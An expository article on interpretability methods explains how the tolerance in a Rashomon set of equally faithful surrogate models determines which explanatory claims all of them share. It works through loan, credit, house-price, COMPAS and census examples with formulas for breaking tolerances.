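# How the faithfulness tolerance determines what equally faithful surrogates have in common

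## Surrogates, faithfulness and the set of equally faithful models

A surrogate model is a simple model that people study in place of a complicated one. In machine learning, the complicated model is usually a trained neural network, called the target network. The surrogate may be a linear formula, a short decision tree or a network with most of its connections removed. Researchers fit the surrogate to the target network's outputs and check that the two behave alike. They then use the surrogate to learn what they cannot read directly from the network, such as which inputs matter and whether they raise or lower the output.

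People want surrogates because of how people make networks. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that engineers specify how a model learns but not what it learns. A dense network, where nearly every unit feeds every unit in the next layer, spreads its calculation over thousands or billions of weights, and reading them one at a time explains little. One way round this is to use a smaller model. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, mention medical diagnosis and sentiment analysis as areas where researchers have tried to transfer what a large network learned to a model they can inspect.

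Many different surrogates may imitate the same network about equally well but give different explanations of it. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) warns of the same problem in engineering, where equally accurate surrogates of a physical simulator can give conflicting explanations of one system.

### How far a surrogate departs from its network

A faithfulness loss is a number for that departure, and lower is better. When the network returns a number, the usual choice is the mean squared difference. Run the network f and the surrogate g on the same n inputs, subtract, square and average:

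L(g) = (1/n) Σ [f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ)]²

Suppose a network gives four loan applicants risk scores of 10, 20, 30 and 40. Surrogate A, which uses only income and debt, gives them 12, 18, 32 and 38. Each score is off by 2, so the surrogate's loss is 4. The table adds two other surrogates and a trivial one, which returns the network's average output for every input.

| Model | Scores for the four applicants | Inputs used | Loss | Excess over the best |
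|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target network | 10, 20, 30, 40 | all | – | – |
| Surrogate A | 12, 18, 32, 38 | income, debt | 4.0 | 0 |
| Surrogate B | 13, 17, 30, 40 | income, age | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Surrogate C | 14, 18, 30, 40 | debt, age | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Trivial surrogate | 25, 25, 25, 25 | none | 125 | 121 |

The trivial surrogate's loss equals the variance of the network's outputs, so it is a natural baseline for comparing surrogates. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, divides a surrogate's mean squared difference from the network by this variance and subtracts the result from 1, which gives R². A perfect imitation of the network scores 1, the trivial surrogate scores 0, and surrogates A and C score 0.968 and 0.960.

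Other losses suit other purposes. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) uses the root mean squared difference over 50,000 synthetic inputs generated near the case being explained. For classifiers, Stanton and colleagues count how often the network and its imitator give the same top label. They also compute the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities the two models assign to every label, not just the top one.

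Each of these numbers depends on the inputs it is averaged over. Eshbaugh trained a network on housing data from the middle 80% of incomes. A linear surrogate matched the network with an R² of about 0.65 on that range, but only 0.289 on the lowest tenth of incomes. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) reports a similar gap for networks trained on balanced brackets and on program code. Simplified versions of those networks looked faithful on data like their training data and less faithful on other data.

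### The Rashomon set

The model class is the collection of candidates that somebody is willing to consider, say all linear formulas in five variables or all decision trees of depth three. The best surrogate is the member of the class with the lowest loss, L\*. The tolerance, ε, is how much worse than L\* another member may be and still count as equally faithful. The Rashomon set consists of every model that gets in:

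R(ε) = { g in the class : L(g) ≤ L\* + ε }

Change the loss function or the dataset and the set changes too, as *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) notes.

The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four witnesses give different accounts of one crime. Breiman (2001) borrowed it for statistics. There are about 140,000 ways to pick five of 30 variables for a linear regression, and Breiman observed that many of the resulting equations generally have an error within 1.0% of the lowest. He printed three such equations as an illustration, and no variable appears in all three. He also trained a small neural network 100 times from different random starting weights and found 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error, "each of which gave a different picture".

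*All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) formally defines the set. It measures the tolerance from a reference model chosen in advance, because the truly best model in the class cannot be identified from a finite sample. The set around any reference in the class contains the set around the best model, so using a reference may admit extra models but leaves none out. *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) measures the tolerance from the model with the lowest loss on the data, as the formula above does.

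Authors write the cut-off in three ways. An absolute cut-off is the highest loss allowed, an excess cut-off is the largest gap allowed above the best loss (this is ε), and a percentage cut-off is that gap as a share of the best loss. In the loan example the best loss is 4.0, so "a loss of at most 4.8", "at most 0.8 above the best" and "within 20% of the best" all include A and B and exclude C.

The three agree only while the best loss stays at 4.0. If a surrogate with a loss of 1.0 is added, the absolute cut-off of 4.8 allows an excess of 3.8, while the 20% rule allows an excess of only 0.2 and excludes every surrogate that was in the set before. This matters more for faithfulness than for accuracy, because noise in real-world labels usually keeps the best loss well above zero, whereas a rich enough surrogate may get very close to a network. A percentage tolerance also depends on how the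 loss is measured, since a 20% increase in mean squared difference is only about a 9.5% increase in root mean squared difference.

All three conventions are in use. Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021) set an absolute cut-off in *Partial Order in Chaos*, noting that too low a value leaves the set empty. Semenova and colleagues set an excess, and *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) uses a percentage. Fisher and colleagues state ε as an excess but compute it as 0.1 times a cross-validated loss (one measured on data held back from fitting), so in effect they admit models up to roughly 10% worse than the reference.

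### Asserting only what every admitted model shares

A large Rashomon set gives an analyst many explanations of one network. A cautious response is to keep only the statements that are true of every model in the set, which are called shared properties or invariants. Laberge and colleagues apply this rule to rankings of input features and state it as "only consider statements on which all models with good performance agree". With ε at 0.8 in the loan example, "the model uses income" is a shared property, but "the model uses debt" is not, because B does not use debt. The breaking tolerance of a statement is the smallest tolerance at which some admitted model contradicts it. It is 0.5 for "uses debt" and 1.0 for "uses income".

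Surrogate A alone cannot support claims of this sort. It shows only that some model using income and debt imitates the network with a loss of 4. To tell whether good imitation needs debt, we have to compare A with alternatives such as B, which omits debt and has a loss 0.5 higher. In general, every model within ε of the best has a property exactly when every model in the class that lacks it is more than ε worse than the best. Running the fitting procedure again and getting A again helps little, since the procedure may simply favour models like A.

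The stronger claim is also harder to check, because one contrary model refutes it but even a thousand agreeing models drawn from the set don't prove it. Fisher and colleagues therefore bound the lowest and highest reliance on a group of variables anywhere in the set. They define a model's reliance as its loss after scrambling those variables across cases, divided by its ordinary loss, so 1 means no reliance and 2 means that scrambling doubles the loss. A computer can find these bounds efficiently for linear models and some of their relatives, but they call doing so for neural networks an open problem. Anyone whose surrogates are sparse networks will probably have to rely on a sample, and can then call a property "shared" only in the sense that no model found so far contradicts it.

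### Accuracy is a different loss

Most published work on Rashomon sets measures a model's error against labels, the recorded true answers, rather than its departure from a network. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, describe the Rashomon effect as the existence of many equally good predictive models for one dataset, and Breiman's regressions are also compared by how well they predict the labels. Poiret, Grigis and colleagues (2023), in *Can we Agree?*, looked for consensus among the explanations of several models on five public datasets, and they too chose models by how well they predicted the labels.

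A surrogate with low faithfulness loss can still have high label error. Eshbaugh trained a network to predict medical insurance charges, and it reached an R² of 0.87 against the real charges. A linear model fitted directly to the charges reached 0.78. A linear surrogate fitted to the network reached 0.92 against the network's predictions but only 0.67 against the charges. The direction of the result is believable, but its size may be unusual. If both linear models were exact least-squares fits scored on the same data, the gap of 0.11 between them would be the part of the network's error that a linear formula could have predicted. That is most of the network's total error of 0.13, and a well-trained network should have less error of this kind.

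Research on distillation, which trains a small "student" network to copy a larger "teacher", gives broader support. When Stanton and colleagues distilled an image classifier into a student with the same design, adding training examples made the student more faithful but less accurate. In language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) finds only a weak correlation between a student's agreement with its teacher and its performance.

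Accuracy can also be mistaken for faithfulness. Stanton and colleagues imagine three independently trained classifiers that get 55%, 75% and 95% of cases right. The weakest can agree with the strongest on at most 60% of cases, while the middle one must agree with the strongest on at least 70%. As a control, they propose distilling another student from a separate teacher by the same procedure. If that student agrees with the original teacher just as often, the agreement comes from both models being right.

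Definitions written for accurate models also apply to faithful surrogates if the network's output replaces the label, but findings about accurate models need a further argument. If all differences are root mean squared differences over the same inputs, a surrogate that differs from the network by d has an error against the labels of at most e + d, where e is the network's own error against the labels. This follows from the triangle inequality. So if a study shows that every model in a class with label error up to c has some property, every surrogate from that class within c − e of the network has it too.

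That margin can be too small to be useful. In the insurance example, a cut-off 10% above the directly fitted linear model's squared error allows a departure of up to 0.13 (in standard deviations of the charges), but the figures above imply that the surrogate departed from the network by at least 0.18, so the guarantee would not cover it. Findings that accurate models disagree carry over to faithful models even less readily. Two accurate models that contradict each other may both imitate the network poorly, so the existence of many accurate models does not show that there are many faithful ones.

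Drawing conclusions about the network itself takes a further step, because the network normally lies outside the model class. Fisher and colleagues faced this problem with COMPAS, a proprietary tool that scores American defendants for their risk of reoffending. They had no access to the model, so they fitted a flexible class of models to its scores for 3,373 defendants in Broward County, Florida. Their loss therefore measured departure from another model's output, which makes this in effect a faithfulness study, though COMPAS was a black box to them and not a known neural network. Every model within their tolerance relied on age, prior offences and the felony charge by a factor of at least 1.77. For race and sex the range was 1.00 to 1.56, so at least one model within the tolerance ignored them and none relied on them heavily.

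To conclude anything about COMPAS from those ranges, they had to assume that the class contains at least one well-performing model that relies on each group of variables to the same degree as COMPAS does. Nobody can verify this from outside. In simulations where they knew the truth, they used linear models to describe an increasingly curved function. Their intervals covered the function's true reliance up to moderate curvature but failed beyond that, mostly because the class no longer contained a well-performing model that matched the function. Larger samples generally made such failures worse, since the intervals narrowed around a biased estimate.

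After settling the loss, the inputs and the class, someone still has to choose the tolerance, ε. Breiman's illustration used 1.0% and Fisher and colleagues used about 10%, both round numbers. In the loan example, a 10% cut-off admits only surrogate A, so income and debt both look indispensable. At 20%, only income looks indispensable. A 25% cut-off also admits surrogate C, and then no input is common to all the admitted models. The network is the same in each case, and few readers would question any of the three percentages. The question is how a figure often adopted by convention determines what people conclude about a network, and what could justify one figure over another.

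## Why shared properties disappear as the tolerance grows

In the loan example, loosening the cut-off from 10% to 25% reduced the number of inputs common to every admitted surrogate from two to none. Loosening the cut-off cannot add a shared property, because it adds models to the Rashomon set without removing any, so a model that lacked the property before is still in the set. A shared property is lost when an added model lacks it.

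### Why a lost property never comes back

If a surrogate's loss is within 0.5 of the best, it is also within 0.8, so the set R(0.5) of surrogates at tolerance 0.5 lies inside R(0.8). Anything true of every model in R(0.8) is then true of every model in R(0.5). The same holds for any two tolerances, so every property shared at the looser one is also shared at the tighter one.

This argument holds only if the loss, inputs and model class stay the same, and only for properties that every admitted model has. Suppose nine of ten admitted models use income, and a looser tolerance admits 90 more that all use it. The share using income rises from 90% to 99%, but using income is still not a shared property, because one model does not use it.

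Sampling can hide the pattern too. An analyst who draws a fresh sample at each tolerance may find a contrary model at 0.5 but miss it at 0.8, so a lost property seems to return. The analyst can prevent this by keeping every contrary model they find.

### Zero tolerance and the trivial surrogate

If the best surrogate is unique and the tolerance is zero, the Rashomon set contains only that surrogate, and everything true of it is a shared property. In the loan example, these properties include both "the model uses debt" and "the model gives the second applicant exactly 18". The rule of believing only what is true of all the models excludes nothing here, because surrogate A is the only model in the set.

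*The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) shows that the zero-tolerance set shrinks to the right model as the data grow, if the class contains that model. But the target network is normally outside the class, so even with unlimited data, some of the best surrogate's features will come from the limits of the class.

When a loss allows ties, even the zero-tolerance set may be large. Semenova and colleagues describe classifiers that split cases at a threshold on one input, using data with a gap between the two classes. Any threshold in that gap classifies every case correctly, so the zero-tolerance set contains all of them. Their example concerns labels, but surrogates judged by how often they disagree with a network can tie in the same way.

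The trivial surrogate, at the other end, ignores its inputs. Most classes contain it, for example as a linear formula with every weight at zero or a tree with no splits. Once it enters the set, the admitted models can't all use a particular input, respond to it in a particular direction, or depend more on one input than another.

The trivial surrogate's excess loss is the variance of the network's outputs minus the best loss. In the loan example, this excess was 121. As a share of the best loss, the excess is R²/(1 − R²), where R² is the best surrogate's score. That is 3,025% for surrogate A, and 186% for a best surrogate with an R² of 0.65. Few people would set a tolerance that loose, so most claims that fail in practice will fail because of a surrogate that fits the network better than the trivial one.

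Claims that set an upper limit can remain true when the tolerance is loose enough to admit the trivial surrogate. For example, Fisher and colleagues found that no model within their tolerance relied heavily on race and sex. The trivial surrogate does not rely on them at all, so admitting it would not contradict that finding.

### The breaking tolerance as the price of dissent

Since a statement fails once and for good, its breaking tolerance is all an analyst needs to know about how it responds to ε. That number equals the extra loss of the cheapest contrary model:

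b(S) = min { L(g) : g in the class, S false of g } − L\*

We can compute a statement's breaking tolerance by fitting the best surrogate overall and the best surrogate for which the statement is false, then subtracting the first loss from the second. The statement is a shared property at every tolerance below that difference. In the loan example, B has the lowest loss of any surrogate that doesn't use debt, so "the model uses debt" stops being shared at a tolerance of 0.5. If the best surrogate overall contradicts a statement, the breaking tolerance is zero and the statement is never shared.

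Joining claims with "and" or "or" changes the tolerance at which they stop holding for every surrogate. "The model uses both income and debt" fails at 0.5, because it fails as soon as either half does. "The model uses income or debt" is true of A, B and C, so it holds until the tolerance reaches 121 and admits the trivial surrogate. A complete ranking of inputs is a long list of comparisons joined by "and", so it fails at the smallest tolerance at which any of them fails.

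When exact minimisation is impossible, a search can still give an upper bound on the breaking tolerance. If the search finds a model that contradicts the claim, the breaking tolerance is at most that model's excess loss. A better search may find one with lower excess loss, so search is more likely to overestimate the breaking tolerance than underestimate it.

### The formula for linear surrogates

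For linear surrogates under squared loss, the minimisation has an exact answer. A linear surrogate multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results, so its output is w·x. Measure the inputs and the network's outputs from their averages, so that the formula needs no constant term, and let ŵ be the weights with the lowest loss. The errors that ŵ leaves have no linear relation to any input, since otherwise a change in the weights would reduce them. It follows that the loss of any other set of weights is

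L(w) = L\* + (w − ŵ)ᵀ A (w − ŵ)

Here A is the matrix whose entry in row j and column k is the average of xⱼxₖ over the data. The last term is the mean squared difference between the outputs of w and ŵ. So for linear surrogates, the tolerance limits how far a surrogate's outputs may be from those of the best surrogate.

The Rashomon set consists of all weights for which that last term is at most ε. These weights fill an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, centred at ŵ. Semenova and colleagues derived this for linear regression, and Laberge and colleagues extended it to additive models, which replace each weighted input with a curve.

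Many claims about a linear surrogate have the form "a·w is positive" for some list of numbers a. With three inputs, a = (1, 0, 0) gives "w₁ is positive" and a = (1, −1, 0) gives "w₁ exceeds w₂". Laberge and colleagues work out the lowest and highest values of a·w in the ellipsoid. With the tolerance written as an excess, these are

a·ŵ ± √ε × √(aᵀA⁻¹a)

If a·ŵ is positive, the claim breaks when the lower value reaches zero. Setting it to zero and solving for ε gives

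breaking tolerance = (a·ŵ)² / (aᵀA⁻¹a)

The numerator is large when the best surrogate satisfies the claim by a wide margin. The denominator is large when changing the weights can change a·w a lot without changing the outputs much. Because the range of a·w grows with the square root of the tolerance, it widens fastest at first. Raising the tolerance from 0 to 0.01 widens the range as much as raising it from 0.01 to 0.04.

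### A worked example with three inputs

Suppose a network sets credit limits and a linear surrogate imitates it using income (x₁), spending (x₂) and age (x₃). The inputs are standardised to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Income and spending have a correlation of 0.8, and age is uncorrelated with both. The best weights are ŵ = (0.6, 0.2, 0.1). The last column of the table shows the breaking tolerance for the same best weights if income and spending were uncorrelated.

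| Statement | Breaking tolerance | Weights of the cheapest contrary model | Breaking tolerance without correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₃ is positive | 0.010 | (0.6, 0.2, 0) | 0.010 |
| w₂ is positive | 0.0144 | (0.76, 0, 0.1) | 0.040 |
| w₁ exceeds w₂ | 0.016 | (0.4, 0.4, 0.1) | 0.080 |
| w₁ is positive | 0.130 | (0, 0.68, 0.1) | 0.360 |
| w₁ + w₂ is positive | 0.576 | (0.2, −0.2, 0.1) | 0.320 |

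The value in the row for w₂ is 0.2² divided by aᵀA⁻¹a. For either income or spending alone, aᵀA⁻¹a is 1/(1 − 0.8²), or about 2.78, so the result is 0.0144. The trivial surrogate, which here has every weight at zero, enters the set when the tolerance reaches 0.602.

Correlation between two inputs makes claims about their individual weights fragile because one input can substitute for the other. The most faithful model without spending raises the weight on income from 0.6 to 0.76, and its outputs hardly change because people with high incomes tend to spend more. In general, the breaking tolerance of a claim about the sign of one weight is the square of that weight times the share of the input's variance that the other inputs cannot predict. For income and spending, that share is 36%.

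The tolerance at which the comparison between the two weights stops holding drops even more, to a fifth of its uncorrelated value. Moving an amount t from one weight to the other changes the output by t(x₁ − x₂), which has a mean square of only 0.4t². Lowering both weights by t changes the output by t(x₁ + x₂), which has a mean square of 3.6t², nine times as much. This is why the claim about the sum holds at larger tolerances. A model that contradicts it must remove most of the combined effect of income and spending, which age cannot replace.

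Stronger correlation widens the gap between the tolerances at which the two claims fail. With a correlation of 0.99, "w₁ is positive" would fail at a tolerance of 0.007 and "w₁ + w₂ is positive" at 0.637. Between those tolerances, an analyst might report confidently that the surrogates respond to income and spending together, without saying which of the two matters.

A claim that holds at large tolerances can still be uninformative. Of the claims of the form "a·w is positive", the one that holds up to the largest tolerance is that a surrogate's outputs correlate positively with those of the best surrogate. It holds until the tolerance reaches 0.602, where the trivial surrogate is admitted, but it implies little more than that the surrogate imitates the network to some degree.

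The breaking tolerance does not depend on the best loss L\*, but a percentage cut-off does, so the same percentage can give very different results for the same ŵ and A. If L\* is 0.05, the best surrogate has an R² of about 0.92, a 10% cut-off is an ε of 0.005, and all five claims in the table hold. If L\* is 0.5, the best surrogate has an R² of about 0.55, a 10% cut-off is an ε of 0.05, and three of the claims fail.

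Other losses and model classes need approximations. For logistic regression, *Variable Importance Clouds* notes that the set has no exact formula and fits an ellipsoid to sampled models. *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (2023) looks for the largest ellipsoid that fits almost entirely inside the true set. That ellipsoid can miss contrary models near the set's edge, so it may overstate a breaking tolerance. Neural networks are harder still because a Rashomon set can include models from several separate low points of the loss, as Semenova and colleagues point out. An ellipsoid around one low point cannot reveal a contrary model with lower loss near another.

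### The utility curve

Laberge and colleagues summarise many breaking tolerances in one curve, the utility u(ε). For each case in a dataset, they list the statements an analyst could make from a single model. With d inputs, there are d statements about whether an input raises or lowers the prediction compared with the average, and d(d − 1)/2 about which of two inputs contributes more. The utility is the share of these statements, over all cases, on which every model in the Rashomon set agrees. Their study of house prices used 15 inputs, so each house has 120 possible statements.

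A case counts only if all the models agree on whether its prediction is above or below average, and two inputs can be compared only if the models agree on the direction of each one's effect. All these conditions become harder to meet as the tolerance admits more models, so the curve can only fall or stay level.

The credit example shows how the curve falls. For an applicant who is one standard deviation above average on all three inputs, each input's contribution equals its weight. There are six possible statements, three directions and three comparisons.

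| Tolerance | What all the surrogates agree on | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.0026 | All three directions and the full ranking | 6/6 |
| 0.0026 to 0.010 | All three directions; income contributes more than spending and more than age | 5/6 |
| 0.010 to 0.0144 | Directions of income and spending; income contributes more than spending | 3/6 |
| 0.0144 to 0.130 | Direction of income | 1/6 |
| Above 0.130 | None of the six | 0 |

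The full ranking disappears first because spending and age have similar weights, so a small adjustment reverses their order. At tolerances between 0.0026 and 0.010, income ranks first in every model, but the order of spending and age differs between models. Laberge and colleagues call such an incomplete ranking a partial order and report it instead of ranking every input in a single list.

The utility curve depends on which statements it counts. In this example it reaches zero at a tolerance of 0.130, but every surrogate still gives income and spending a positive combined weight up to a tolerance of 0.576. That property isn't among the six statements counted. Surrogates can therefore have properties in common even when the utility is zero, and adding claims about groups of correlated inputs could raise the curve considerably.

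When two inputs in the housing data had a rank correlation above 0.55, Laberge and colleagues kept only one, because they suspected that correlated inputs would make the disagreements worse. Doing this in the credit example would remove spending and raise the best weight on income to 0.76. The claim "The weight on income is positive" would then fail at a tolerance of 0.578 instead of 0.130. But the weight on income would now include much of what spending contributed, so the claim would be close to the earlier one about income and spending together. A reader who did not know that spending had been removed could easily take it for a claim about income alone.

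### Why a richer class can make every claim more fragile

Removing spending also made the model class smaller. When spending is put back, surrogates can use it instead of income, and the breaking tolerance drops from 0.578 to 0.130. More generally, a richer class offers more ways to contradict a claim with little loss of faithfulness.

One addition can weaken every claim at once. Suppose the analyst adds a credit score that equals the best surrogate's output plus independent random noise with variance 0.01. The score contains no new information about the network, so the best surrogate does not use it and the best loss stays the same. But a surrogate that uses only the score has an excess loss of just 0.01, and it contradicts all five claims in the first table. All five now break at tolerances below 0.01, even the claim about the sum, whose breaking point drops from 0.576 to 0.0098.

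The claims concerned how surrogates use income, spending and age, and there is now a faithful surrogate that does not need to use them directly. This can happen without the network changing or any surrogate becoming less faithful. The analyst has to decide whether such a surrogate is an acceptable explanation. If the network never received the credit score as an input, there is a good case for excluding surrogates that use it from the class.

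Enlarging the class can also make a property stay shared up to a larger tolerance, if it lowers the best loss. Suppose we add to the loan example a surrogate that uses income and debt and has a loss of 1.0. The best model without debt still has a loss of 4.5, so "the model uses debt" now stops being shared at a tolerance of 3.5 instead of 0.5. Under an absolute cut-off, enlarging the class cannot preserve a property for longer, because the larger class keeps all the old models that lack the property and may add better ones.

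Laberge and colleagues saw something like this when they compared three classes of additive models for house prices. Contrary to their expectation, the smallest class lost utility fastest as the excess tolerance grew. They suspected that its models fitted the training data worst, so the same excess admitted worse models. The classes were also not strictly nested, because smooth quadratic curves cannot reproduce the corners of straight-line segments. The result therefore doesn't contradict the argument about adding models to a fixed class.

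Results from Semenova and colleagues suggest when each effect is likely to dominate. They fitted decision trees of increasing depth and polynomials of increasing degree to 52 datasets, measuring error against labels. As the class grew, the best loss first fell and then levelled off. Breaking tolerances may rise or fall while the best loss is falling, but once it is level, enlarging the class can only lower them or leave them unchanged.

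### How fast the set grows

The number of models in the set grows much faster than the tolerance, but it is a poor guide to how many properties the models still share. For linear surrogates with p weights, the volume of the ellipsoid is proportional to ε raised to the power p/2. Doubling the tolerance multiplies the volume by about 2.8 with three weights and by about 10¹⁵ with a hundred, but in both cases the range of any one weight widens by only 41%. Semenova and colleagues also show that the volume does not depend on the values the model is fitting. Two networks evaluated on the same inputs therefore have linear Rashomon sets of equal volume, even if claims about one stop holding at a much smaller tolerance than claims about the other.

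The most detailed results on growth come from *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2025), which studies how accurately classifiers predict labels. It places no limits on the class of models, so any assignment of yes or no to N records is a model, and there are 2ᴺ models. The most accurate one gives each record its more probable answer. Changing the answer for record i reduces expected accuracy by wᵢ/N, where wᵢ is 0 if the two outcomes are equally likely and 1 if the outcome is certain. A model is in the set if its expected accuracy is at most ε below that of the most accurate model.

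Dai and colleagues prove that, for large N, the size of the set grows roughly as B(ε)ᴺ, where B rises from 1 at zero tolerance to 2 when the set contains every model. If the weights wᵢ are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and ε is small, B is about exp(π√(ε/3)), so quadrupling the tolerance roughly squares the number of models. On a dataset of 1,000 German credit records, raising ε from 0.005 to 0.02 increased the number of models from 5 × 10⁶⁵ to 6 × 10¹¹⁹.

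Those figures would be smaller for faithfulness than for accuracy. When the loss is the rate of disagreement with a network, each answer that differs from the network's adds the full 1/N to the loss, because the network's answer to every record is known. A tolerance of 0.005 on 1,000 records allows five disagreements, which gives about 8 × 10¹² possible models. A tolerance of 0.02 allows 20 and gives about 3 × 10⁴¹. The set still grows enormously, but many of the models in the accuracy version qualify only because some outcomes are hard to predict.

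Most of this growth removes no further agreement about individual records. In the unrestricted class, the claim "every model gives record i the same answer" fails once the tolerance reaches wᵢ/N, because a model can change that answer without changing any others. With 1,000 records, every such claim has failed by a tolerance of 0.001. The set at 0.02 is about 10⁵⁴ times larger than the set at 0.005, but even in the smaller set there is no record on which all the models agree.

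Size does affect what an analyst is likely to find by sampling. Dai and colleagues prove that, for large datasets and small tolerances, almost all the models in their set lie close to the tolerance limit. Similarly, in the disagreement count above, about 98% of the models within 20 disagreements have exactly 20. A uniform random draw from such a set will therefore nearly always produce one of its least faithful models.

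Ordinary training draws models differently. Dai and colleagues also trained logistic regressions with varied settings and kept those within the tolerance. On average, these models used about 40% of the tolerance on the German credit data, 15% on a census dataset and 2% on a set of health records. Repeated training may therefore leave much of the Rashomon set unexplored, and a claim can look stable across hundreds of runs even though a model within the tolerance contradicts it.

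## What happened when researchers varied the tolerance

Repeated training can miss contrary models, so it helps to study model classes where a computer can calculate the highest and lowest values that any admitted model gives. Laberge and colleagues studied three such classes: additive models of house prices, kernel models of COMPAS scores and random forests for census incomes. They also gave a small example with five neural networks, where the right answer is known.

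### Five networks and a known answer

In the small example, two inputs are equally important because they play exactly the same part. Laberge and colleagues trained five small networks on the problem and measured how much each input contributed. On average across the networks, one of the two inputs contributed more. Four networks ranked that input higher, but the network with the second-lowest error ranked it lower.

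If we accept only rankings shared by all five networks, we correctly leave the two inputs unranked. But this result depends on the tolerance. A tolerance that admits only the best network gives a false ranking, and one that admits the best two removes it. It was also lucky that the one network that doesn't share the false ranking came second. If it had come last, a tolerance that admitted the other four would still have given the false ranking.

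Accidental agreement of this kind is common in small sets of networks. By symmetry, an independently trained network is equally likely to favour either input, so k networks all favour the same one with probability 2/2ᵏ. That is 50% for two networks, 12.5% for four and about 0.2% for ten. An analyst who makes 40 such independent comparisons with four networks should expect about five accidental agreements.

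The networks also learn from the same data, so they may not be independent. If one input happens to fit the sample slightly better, most networks may favour it, and training more of them will not correct the error. A looser tolerance could correct it by admitting models that favour the other input, since they fit only slightly worse.

Laberge and colleagues prove that when all the admitted models share a relation between inputs, the rankings from existing methods also include it. So their rule can omit a comparison that an average would make, but it cannot contradict the average.

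### House prices

The house-price study used 1,446 houses and 15 inputs. The models were splines, which are curves made of joined pieces, and the three classes differed in the degree of the splines. For each class, Laberge and colleagues plotted utility (the share of statements that all the admitted models agree on) against excess loss.

Each curve starts at 1, no matter how badly the best model in the class fits, and then falls. Laberge and colleagues chose an excess of 200, near the bend in the curves.

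The units of the 200 are unclear. The paper defines a squared loss, which would be in squared dollars, but it describes the excess in dollars. The predictions for the cheapest house suggest that the 200 is not in squared dollars. Models within the tolerance priced that house at anything from 40,000 to 83,000 dollars, so at least one of them differed from the best model's price by 21,500 dollars or more. If the excess were 200 squared dollars, the mean squared difference between an admitted model's predictions and the best model's could be at most 200. Even if the two models differed on only one of the 1,446 houses, their prices for that house could differ by no more than √(200 × 1,446), or about 540 dollars.

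The range makes sense if the 200 dollars is an increase in root mean squared error. Suppose the best model has a root mean squared error of 25,000 dollars. Raising it to 25,200 adds about 10 million squared dollars to the mean squared error, an increase of 1.6%. A model with this higher error can have outputs that differ from the best model's by about 3,200 dollars in root mean square.

The range for a single house can be much wider than that, because the model that gives the most extreme prediction differs from house to house. For additive models with p weights, the squared half-width averages p times ε over the houses used for fitting. With 46 weights, or about three for each input, a typical half-width would be √46 times 3,200 dollars, close to the reported 21,500.

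Even a tolerance of 1.6% allows the highest prediction for this house to be twice the lowest. Every prediction in the range is still below the average price, so we can look for a shared explanation of why the models price the house below average. Garage area is no longer part of that explanation because the direction of its effect differs between models. Few users of a price model would notice an extra 200 dollars of average error, so it is hard to defend a claim about garage area that holds only if we exclude the models with that extra error.

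These models predict recorded sale prices, so the result concerns accuracy. For surrogates of a network, the same 200-dollar tolerance would probably be stricter. If the best surrogate differed from its network by 5,000 dollars instead of 25,000, that tolerance would allow a typical half-width of about 9,700 dollars with the same 46 weights.

### COMPAS scores

The COMPAS study most resembles the use of surrogates, because its models imitate another system's scores. Following the design of Fisher and colleagues, Laberge and colleagues fitted kernel models, which score a defendant by comparing them with defendants whose scores are known. The regularised loss was the mean squared difference from the COMPAS scores plus a penalty for complicated functions. They admitted every model whose regularised loss was at most 2% above the minimum.

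As with linear surrogates, a model's excess loss includes the mean squared difference between its outputs and the best model's, but here it also includes a penalty on that difference. If the minimum loss were half the variance of the COMPAS scores, a 2% tolerance would admit only models whose outputs had a root-mean-square difference from the best model's of at most 10% of the scores' standard deviation.

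Even models this similar differed on whether race raised or lowered the score that Laberge and colleagues were explaining. In all of them, age raised the score and mattered more than any other input. An analyst who set the tolerance at zero, and so looked only at the best model, would probably have reported a direction for race too, which the models within the 2% tolerance do not support.

Fisher and colleagues found a model within roughly 10% of their reference that ignored race and sex. In the later study, the models already disagreed about race at a tolerance of 2%. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Fisher and colleagues measured reliance across all defendants, while the later study explained individual scores. Still, an unusually loose tolerance is unlikely to explain the loss of the claim about race.

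At this tolerance, the scores and recorded inputs are not enough to determine the direction of race's effect, so these results do not show that COMPAS ignores race. Laberge and colleagues caution that their models use 7 features, while the real system uses 137. This also affects the claim about age. If older and younger defendants tend to answer the missing questions differently, age may stand in for those answers in every surrogate. The models would then agree on age partly because they all lack the same information.

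Interpreting such agreement would require a wider set of models. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025), which deals with predicting labels, enlarges the tolerance to allow for an unobserved variable and bounds the probability that the enlarged set contains the models of interest. The analyst also adds a margin for sampling error. The bound on the chance of missing a model falls with the sample size and with the square of that margin. For COMPAS, an analyst would have to judge how large an allowance to make for so many missing inputs. A larger allowance could remove the agreement on age but could not restore the agreement on race.

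### Forests for census income

A random forest averages the outputs of many decision trees. Laberge and colleagues drew forests from a collection of 1,000 trees that predict income from census records. They set an absolute cut-off at an error rate of 0.17, about 0.03 above the best. The forests agreed on slightly more than half of the possible statements (a utility of 0.54).

The table puts the three cut-offs side by side.

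| Data | What the loss measures | Cut-off as stated | As a share of the best loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | Error on sale prices | Excess of 200 dollars | About 1.6% of squared error, if the best model is off by 25,000 dollars |
| COMPAS | Departure from COMPAS scores, plus a penalty | 2% above the minimum | 2% |
| Census income | Error rate on labels | At most 0.17 | About 21% |

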